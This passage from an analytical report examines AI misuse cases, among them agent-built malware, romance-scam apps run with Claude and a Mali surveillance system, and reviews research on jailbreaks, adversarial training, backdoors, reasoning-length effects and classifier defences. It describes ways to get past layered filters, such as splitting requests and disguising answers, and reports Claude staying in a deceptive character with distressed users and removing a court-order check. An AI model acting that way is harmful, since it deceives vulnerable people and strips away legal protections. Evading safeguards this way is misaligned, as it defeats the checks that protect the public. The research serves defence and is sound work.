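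Spies have long written their own malware and replaced it once security products could detect it. The actor GTG-20006 had AI agents do this. The agents checked whether security products detected the malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Other agents set up the websites and emails that the actor used to trick people into giving access to their accounts. The human operators chose the targets and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust these workflows.

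AI mostly helped this state espionage group work faster and at greater volume. The group already had the skill to write malware and break into ministries. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because attackers can now get round a new detection faster than defenders can develop the next one. But it qualifies this with "at least in theory", and it doesn't compare how long the group took to rebuild its tools with and without AI.

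GTG-50014 is a loose group of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same member then copied over 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate break-in, an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

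The number of stolen tokens is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because an ordinary program can copy a large database quickly. The three-hour break-in is better evidence, because each step required understanding an unfamiliar system. Anthropic says the operators often didn't understand their victims' systems and left the details to the model. If so, AI added some skill as well as speed. But ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and the report gives no times for comparable earlier break-ins.

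The criminals also stole AI keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations at the victim's expense.

A lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media, among others, is a more likely example of AI increasing an attacker's skill. This person got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, in some cases through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Anthropic judges that campaigns like this would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. This is an expert opinion rather than a measurement, and there may have been no way to measure it.

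### Google's reports of September and November 2026

Google's threat analysts publish a report every few months, and the reports often announce a new stage in attackers' use of AI. In November 2025, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* said that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity gains and had entered a "new operational phase". The February 2026 edition reported productivity gains again, and the May 2026 edition described use on an industrial scale. According to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, Google also reported in May that it had found the first zero-day exploit it believes someone developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Comparing the cases shows what changed more clearly than comparing these descriptions.

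One case in the September 2026 edition involves TeamPCP, a group that had been attacking software indexes such as PyPI since March. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that the group used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. The group already knew how to steal credentials, so the main gain was speed. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* likewise describes attackers' current advantage as efficiency.

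In the November 2026 edition of their report, Google's analysts say they believe Russian-speaking hackers carried out the first cyberattack in which no human took part at any stage of the break-in (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' system watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaw each update fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it against sites that might not have installed the update yet. Judging by the stolen data, the victims appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites.

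People still built this system and decided what it was for, and one of its files had instructions for where to enter the keys for the AI services. "Fully automated" applies only to the break-ins. The two reports don't show that attackers made this advance between September and November, because investigators may find an operation long after it starts. Anthropic's September report had already described scheduled jobs that collected data from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement.

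Many automated attacks fail. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws in the programming language on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. The new tools also leave obvious traces, which should help defenders who are looking for them. But an attacker who can make attempts with little effort may not mind if most of them fail.

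Otto also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. The monthly count was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance alone. But the count includes all attackers, whether or not they used AI, and it would also rise if investigators got better at noticing zero-days.

Google and Anthropic both found attackers using PentAGI, a free framework that lets agents carry out the successive stages of a break-in. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of intrusions at machine speed with similar tools. Because attackers can download such a framework instead of building one, a small group could soon copy much of what only a few attackers could do in 2025.

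### Doubts about autonomy

SecurityWeek's article accepts that AI adds speed and scale, but argues that it doesn't change the basic contest, in which attackers find flaws, defenders fix them, and new software brings new flaws. Anthropic's September report partly supports this view. None of the operations it describes depended on a completely new technique, and humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

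Anthropic replies that although the techniques haven't changed, one person with some computing can now do work that once required a team, which makes it worthwhile to attack victims who used to be too much trouble. It also distinguishes an AI's autonomy from the harm done with it, noting that a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its report.

This reply is convincing about the number of attacks. Suppose a break-in takes 40 hours of skilled work. A criminal who works 2,000 hours a year can then carry out 50. If AI does 90% of the work, the same criminal can carry out 500. If AI does all of it, the number is limited by money, computing power and the supply of vulnerable targets instead of working hours. Automating the last 10% could therefore matter more than automating the first 90%, even if each attack does no more damage than before.

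The same reasoning counts against some claims about full autonomy. Extortionists still have to negotiate with victims and turn stolen data into money, and neither company reports a case in which AI did all of this alone. Automating the break-in removes one limit on the number of victims, but these other tasks may then limit it instead.

### Dating apps with 4,700 invented people

A China-based app studio, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, and users in the United States paid for the messages.

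That is almost 170,000 messages a day. Without AI, the studio would have needed about 350 people each writing one message a minute for eight hours, every day. AI clearly added volume, and the work took much less skill than a break-in because it only involved keeping a friendly conversation going.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people whom the studio hired as gig workers. They took video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the app was real. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send.

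The studio didn't need a jailbreak for the chats. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed that users thought they were paying to talk to a person. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic examined, including some where a user mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

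Anthropic gives no figure for what the users lost. The main official US figures for fraud as a whole come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It recorded losses of $929 million to confidence and romance fraud and $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025. Total reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to PPC Land.

In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. This was about 4% of all reported losses. Total losses grew by about $4.3 billion, so AI-related losses would explain only about a fifth of the increase even if all of them were new. Because there is no figure for 2024, the data don't show how fast AI-related fraud is growing.

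SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor. The figure probably does undercount fraud that involved AI, since someone who spent weeks talking to one of the studio's characters might never find out that AI was involved and would have no reason to mention it in a complaint. But it could overstate the harm that AI added, because some of the same criminals would have cheated some of the same people without it.

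### Seventy news sites with few readers

Anthropic traced GTG-54002, one of the influence operations in the September report, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching account on X, and over 250 more fake accounts posted comments. The agency seems to have worked for whoever paid, since the sites sometimes took opposite sides. It had the same stories rewritten with different political slants for different countries.

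AI let the agency publish more articles and cover many countries without the writers and translators it would otherwise have needed. But most of the articles got little visible response from real readers. Anthropic placed the operation in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far such content spreads beyond the accounts that first post it.

Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. That may be part of the explanation, but the agency seems to have had nearly three months, and probably longer, to find readers. The sites were already publishing in September 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards.

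A more likely explanation is that the difficulty lay in finding an audience rather than in producing articles. The operations in the report that actually reached the most people supplied established outlets, such as Russian state media and a radio station in the Central African Republic. These outlets already had an audience, whereas the agency had to attract one. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which arguments had little effect on people who rarely came across them.

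### A surveillance system built by one consultant

In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic calls this case GTG-50027. The system covers all three of the country's mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards in total. It can collect call records, text messages and voice calls, recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, and flag people who use encryption. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

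Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the court-order check from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

Claude did the work of a software team, so it added skill, or at least saved the cost of hiring people who had it. An intelligence service could perhaps have bought a similar system from a commercial supplier, so Claude may have saved money and time rather than provided a wholly new ability. But a project that needs fewer engineers also involves fewer people who might object to it or tell a journalist.

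Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the intelligence service already had the system and runs it on its own machines with a local model, so the ban stopped further development with Claude but not the surveillance. The dating studio, by contrast, needed constant answers from Claude, so losing access could interrupt its business immediately.

### More misuse, or more of it found?

Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but poor evidence of how common it is. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable ones it found. Even its larger study covers only people it caught, and treats each account as one actor, although the September report describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news.

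Developers also see only part of each operation. Anthropic can see someone use Claude to write propaganda or malware, but it usually has to rely on others to find out what happened next. It can't see what the same person does with an open-weight model on their own computer. Google's investigators also see break-ins from the victims' side, but mostly at organisations that noticed a problem and asked for help.

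Both companies have commercial reasons to publish these cases. Google sells threat intelligence and incident response, and Anthropic benefits if its newest models look safe. Anthropic reports that, apart from one distillation campaign, none of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, which it credits to their safeguards against hacking. But Fable 5 came out only in the summer of 2026, so criminals had little time to misuse it before the reporting period ended in August. Anthropic's admissions deserve more trust, because it gains nothing by reporting that Claude stayed in character with distressed users or helped build a surveillance system for a whole country.

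Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. Microsoft, for example, had already published a report on the method that GTG-20006 used to reach hotel guests through their Wi-Fi. The report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but only the developer's own records can show how much of the work AI did. News articles such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarise the developer's evidence without independently checking it.

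The rise from 33% to 56% is especially hard to interpret, because detection improved during the same year. Let *m* be the true share of misusers who are medium-risk or higher. Suppose Anthropic catches and documents a fraction *a* of them, and a fraction *b* of the low-risk ones. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts in the data is then

[*m* / (1 − *m*)] × (*a* / *b*).

In the study, this ratio rose about 2.5-fold, from about 0.50 to 1.28. A real change in *m* could have caused this, but so could a 2.5-fold rise in *a*/*b* with no change in behaviour. Changes in both probably contributed.

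Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they see the growing number of requests for help inside victims' networks as a sign of real change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because better detection of such requests would produce the same increase. They also say the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising share of a selected group of accounts can't establish that.

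If Anthropic has kept the records, it could answer much of the question by running the same detectors on random samples of old and new activity. That would hold *a* and *b* roughly constant, so any remaining rise would reflect what users did. It still wouldn't count attackers who had moved to open-weight models, and more may move as Anthropic's safeguards improve.

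## Whether size and computing power make models more robust

Better models help criminals, but they might also be harder to attack. People who expect this usually have one of three claims in mind:

- A larger model resists attacks better even if nobody has trained it to.
- A larger model gains more from training against attacks.
- A model resists attacks better when it reasons for longer before answering.

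The evidence is weak for the first claim, fairly good for the second within narrow limits, and mixed for the third.

### Size alone

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and not spam. Each text has a right answer, so it is clear when an attack has worked. Their main attack, GCG, uses the model's weights to find ten tokens that push the model towards the wrong answer when added to the end of the text.

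The models came from the open Pythia family and had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. When they sorted film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. When the models compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

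In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) an attacker needs. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight chat model with ordinary safety training. The table gives the compute, in trillions of operations, needed to succeed on half of the forbidden requests, and the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

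| Attack | 0.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion | Success within ten steps, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% to 73% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% to 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% to 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little. This overstates the protection against the first kind. The computation needed for GCG rose 20-fold, but each step of GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times, so a model with about 15 times as many weights needs about 15 times as much computation per step. That leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for anything else. The larger model did resist better, as the fall from 99% to 73% shows, but most of the extra computation went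 into running it. An attacker would choose the templates anyway, since a modern graphics processor can do 23 trillion operations in about a second.

Safety training made a bigger difference than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, after successive stages of its post-training. The templates' success rate rose from 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning to 67% after training on people's preferences and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

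### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it the right response to each attack. It comes from image recognition, where researchers found in 2014 that changes too small to see could make a model mislabel a picture. Howe and colleagues used it as a loop:

1. Attack a sample of the training examples, using the current version of the model.
2. Add the attacked examples, with their correct answers, to a pool.
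3. Train the model on a mixture of examples from the pool and ordinary ones.
4. Return to the first step and attack the updated model.

Each round added 200 attacked examples and trained the model on 1,000 examples in total. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

Ordinary training looks for a model *f* that makes the average loss small, where the loss *L* measures how far the model's answer to an input *x* is from the correct answer *y*. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst case instead:

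min over *f* of E[ max over *t* in *T* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*) ].

Here *T* is the set of changes *t* that an attacker might make to the input without changing the correct answer, and E is the average over examples. The weak point is *T*, because the developer can't know in advance every change an attacker might try, as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*.

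### What it costs to defend a model ten times larger

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed Howe and colleagues' data to find out how the compute needed for adversarial training grows with model size. The main analysis covers eight Pythia spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. For each one, Canale added up the compute, including the search for attacks, needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% or less while keeping accuracy on ordinary email within two percentage points of the original.

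For a model with *N* weights, this compute grew as *N*^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent from 0.42 to 0.78. All the models had trained on the same amount of text, so their pre-training compute grew in proportion to *N*. Defence therefore took a share of pre-training compute that shrank as

*N*^0.60 / *N* = *N*^(−0.40),

from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

If the exponent is between 0 and 1, a larger model costs more to defend, but defence takes a smaller share of the budget. Suppose a model costs $1 million to pre-train and $1,000 to defend. With an exponent of 0.60, a model ten times larger would cost $10 million to pre-train and about $4,000 to defend, because 10^0.60 is about 4. With an exponent of 1, defence would cost $10,000 and take the same share as before. With an exponent of 1.2, it would cost about $16,000, and if growth continued at that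 rate, defence would eventually take up the whole budget.

Larger models have this advantage because they need fewer examples. The number needed fell as *N*^(−0.42), so a model ten times larger reached the target with about 38% as many. Each example took roughly ten times as much compute, so total compute was again nearly four times higher.

The exponent may be too low. To use similar amounts of computing power on each model, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. This probably made defending the small models appear to take more computing power than it needed to. The four smallest models were all trained for the same number of rounds, but the exponent for those four alone could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. Canale's result also comes from a closer analysis of an existing experiment,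 so it doesn't independently confirm that experiment's findings.

### When the attack isn't the one in training

These savings apply to models that face the same kind of attack they trained on. Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers against a much weaker attack, which adds random tokens. Canale found that none of those classifiers, whatever their size, ever reached the 10% target against GCG. GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

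A much smaller change can also defeat the training. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that put adversarial tokens at the end of a text, then moved those tokens. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. This is the best evidence that size helps a defence generalise. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model resisted the attack reliably.

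Training a model against one kind of attack can make another kind work better. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights before and after extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. The success rate of PAIR, which also uses ordinary language, fell from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of GCG, which produces strange strings of tokens, rose from 36% to 67%.

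Canale found something similar with backdoors in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor at every size. When the defender didn't know it, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. In all these cases, knowing what the attacker will do seems to matter more than having a larger model.

### Whether attackers can outspend defenders

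Attackers can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time against spam classifiers as the defender used more for adversarial training. The attacker's compute had to grow roughly as *D*^*s*, where *D* is the defender's compute, and *s* was below 1 at every model size. If *s* were 0.7, for example, the attacker would need only 62% more compute when the defender doubled theirs.

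At any given model size, attackers gain on defenders when both sides double their compute. But this advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually come out ahead if the trend continues.

The comparison of growth rates leaves out that the defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to optimise the hostile tokens separately for every email. In one test, an attack that used 0.0001% of the model's pre-training compute per email succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pre-training compute, about as much as attacking ten emails, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. This strongly favours the defender, unless the attacker finds something like a universal jailbreak, which can be reused many times after a single search.

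### Reasoning for longer

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a developer can let it write more. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported how writing more affected the robustness of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested.

Longer reasoning helped most when the model had a clear rule to follow. In some tasks it had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked span of text that the attacker controlled. In others it had to use a web page that contained hostile instructions to answer a question. In most of these settings, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Forty human testers also tried to get forbidden answers from o1-preview. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five levels of reasoning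 and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels.

Longer reasoning helped much less when an automated attacker could freely reword a harmful request. The attacker usually removed the obvious bad intent and got a useful answer within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of these answers didn't clearly break the model's rules, so reasoning longer couldn't reveal a clear violation. A poisoner who claims to be a nurse poses the same problem, since the model can't work out who is typing however long it reasons.

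Wu, Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 open-weight models (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025). When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000, one model with 32 billion weights ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

They also found that in another model, the reasoning itself stayed free of the planted task about 90% of the time at the lower limit, but less than 20% of the time at the higher one. Longer reasoning has more chances to go wrong, as does a larger number of queries. This may be harmless if the attacker sees only the final answer, but it matters if the model writes a password in reasoning that the attacker can read, or calls a tool before it has finished thinking.

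Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues describe a prompt that makes a model think less, and this attack worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. It may be fairly easy to notice, because a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models were less robust than smaller ones when someone inserted a short, irrelevant thought into their reasoning. Anyone can insert such a thought if the model's weights are public, but few outsiders can do so with a closed model.

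### Reasoning about an input the model has misread

Zaremba and colleagues had less success with images altered to fool a model. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input. If the part of the model that processes images misidentifies a beetle in an altered photograph, the model will reason about the wrong thing.

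They tested this on 200 altered images, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Some of the models had previously had adversarial training on images.

| Model | Adversarial training | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | none | 13.0% | 18.0% |
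| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | none | 27.0% | 27.5% |

The two large models chose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so only the gains are comparable. Their gains were small, which suggests that size doesn't replace adversarial training. But with 200 images, the difference between LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points and FARE's 9.5 could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment gives stronger support. The attacker had access to the models' weights and altered an image step by step, while the defender repeated a protective instruction up to five times in the prompt. The repetition raised the average number of steps to a successful attack from 25 to 63 for the heavily trained model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained one. However, the extra compute came from a longer prompt, which is slightly different from longer reasoning.

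In Anthropic's computer-use tests of Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking stopped the weaker version of Gray Swan's attacker but made little difference against the stronger one.

### Better models as attackers

A more capable model can also write better attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested over 600 pairs of models, where one model tried to jailbreak the other. They first removed the attacking models' refusals, which took about 1,500 training examples. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

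Stronger models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. What predicted success best was the gap between the two. Let logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and let *δ* be the logit of the attacker's exam score minus the logit of the target's. The typical relationship was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79.

Given up to 25 tries at each request, an attacker that scores 80% on the exam would succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%, 31% against one that also scores 80%, and 10% against one that scores 90%.

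If the formula is right, an unchanged service becomes less safe whenever somebody releases a stronger open-weight model. If attackers' models and their targets improve at the same pace, the attack success rate stays the same. Defenders benefit because open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A developer can also use its own strongest model to look for weaknesses before release, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

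Panfilov and colleagues also use the formula to predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake people, but this prediction is much less convincing. They give a human attacker an exam score of 89.8%, but skill at jailbreaking may have little to do with exams, and a person who finds a trick on one request can reuse it on the next. GAO's investigators, who had hours rather than 25 tries, still got past all four chatbots.

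Safety training, rather than capability itself, may explain why more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into that training. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that these models' safety training was unusually strict, and Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests as well.

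### From small models to the largest

Canale's largest spam classifier had 2.6 billion weights. Extending the curve to a model with a trillion weights would mean a 385-fold increase in size, more than the entire range of the original data. The curve may also bend. In separate experiments on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights, Canale measured the resources needed to correct false answers and risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power. The exponents were well below 1 over the whole range but rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

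The tasks also differ, because a spam classifier chooses between two answers, one of which is right, whereas a chatbot has to decide whether a request is acceptable when reasonable people might disagree. GCG also needs the target's weights, so an attacker targeting a closed service has to reuse strings that worked on an open model. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' test, strings made with a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion weights worked on 15% of requests to a Qwen3 model with 8 billion.

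Results from leading models give little reason to expect more capable models to be more robust. CAISI found no consistent link between capability and robustness. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than the more capable Opus 5 in coding but worse in computer use.

Howe and colleagues found that a defence works best against attacks like those it trained on. This finding is the most likely to carry over, because it held for every model size they tested. Their figures on computing power are probably most useful for the separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, since those are classifiers too.

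## Filters, layered safeguards and how defences are tested

Refusal training is part of the model, so an attacker who finds the right wording can get past it. Many developers therefore add classifiers, which judge a conversation separately and can block an answer that the model was willing to give. There are four main kinds:

- An input classifier reads the user's request.
- An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway.
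- An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request.
- A probe reads the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing the text.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each text a score, and the system blocks anything above a threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous. With a low threshold, the classifier might catch 99 of them but also block 5,000 harmless requests. With a higher threshold, it might catch only 90 but block 500 harmless requests. Most of the blocked requests are harmless in both cases because dangerous ones are so rare.

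The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *H* the harm done by answering a dangerous one, and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking does less damage on average if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which means *q* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. This can justify refusing many innocent questions about viruses, though estimates of *H* for a rare catastrophe are mostly guesswork.

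Moving a filter's threshold reduces either missed harmful requests or refused harmless ones but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests can't distinguish a better classifier from a stricter threshold, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced in December therefore also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

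### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* described a pair of filters, one for inputs and one for outputs, that had been through thousands of hours of red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system). The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what is harmful and what is allowed. A model uses it to generate training examples, so the developer can change the rules and produce new examples to match. But the filters added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), whose *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's successor system.

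The successor began with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Some answers look harmless without the question, for instance if the user has told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The exchange classifier makes this kind of disguise harder to use, but it used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because the output now needed a larger classifier.

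Anthropic then cut the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms, since it doesn't refuse anyone itself. It cost about a third as much to run as the better one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was

1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

of the cost of running the better classifier on everything.

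The final version uses a probe for the first stage. At each token, the probe multiplies the numbers in the model's internal activity by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small classifier. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, which lowers the total from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly the eightfold reduction they report.

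A probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Simple training on these labels would lead the probe to flag the harmless openings of harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, and averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a refusal.

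Paid testers tried to find a single method that would get each system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
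|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computation is easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no more robust than the old pair, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 15% of the time. The bounties, some questions and the protected models also changed between tests. Much of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% came before the redesign, since Anthropic's later version of the old pair had a rate of only 0.073%.

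Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that produces detailed enough answers to all eight questions, and they report that nobody found one for the final system in about 1,736 hours of red-teaming. The one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, produced answers to at least six, so it would arguably count as universal under the usual definition, which requires only most of the questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Boundary Point Jailbreaking has since automated much of that effort.

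### When a second filter adds little

People often argue for layers of defence by multiplying. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the argument goes, only 1% will get past both. But the correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed),

and the second factor is 10% only if the filters fail independently. Suppose 10% of attacks use a disguise that neither filter can read, and both filters catch everything else. Each filter misses 10%, and together they still miss 10%.

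Most real pairs will fall somewhere in between. If both filters miss a share *m* of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both filters. That is more than half the 10% that would get past one filter, and over five times the 1% that independence would give. Even this figure assumes that attackers don't change their methods. If they learn which disguise works, they will all use it, and the share that gets through could approach 100%.

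Attackers also got past both of Anthropic's original classifiers with a single set of instructions. They scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless-looking text to get past the input classifier, and told the model to disguise its answer to get past the output classifier. The disguises did make the model less accurate. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such attack and to 32.3% with another. But the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

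Layers help more when they work differently. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, two separate classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with a classifier's. Averaging the probe's scores with one classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. This may be because the probe works from the model's own interpretation of the text, so it may catch an encoded attack that the model can decode but a smaller classifier misses. But the probe and the classifier were trained on much the same examples, so they probably miss some of the same attacks.

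An attacker may also be able to beat the layers separately, as *STACK* (2025) showed by breaking a series of safeguards one component at a time. Suppose each of two filters lets through one disguise in 1,000. An attacker who has to beat both at once, without knowing which one blocked an attempt, might need a million attempts, but might need only about 2,000 if they can tell which filter was responsible. A developer can give the same refusal whichever filter is triggered, but an answer that stops halfway still reveals that the request got through.

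### Attackers who know the defence

Defences tend to do best against attacks like those their designers had seen, but real attackers can study a defence and look for something it misses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes for 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attacks that revised each attempt based on the previous one, and also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

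| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | over 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

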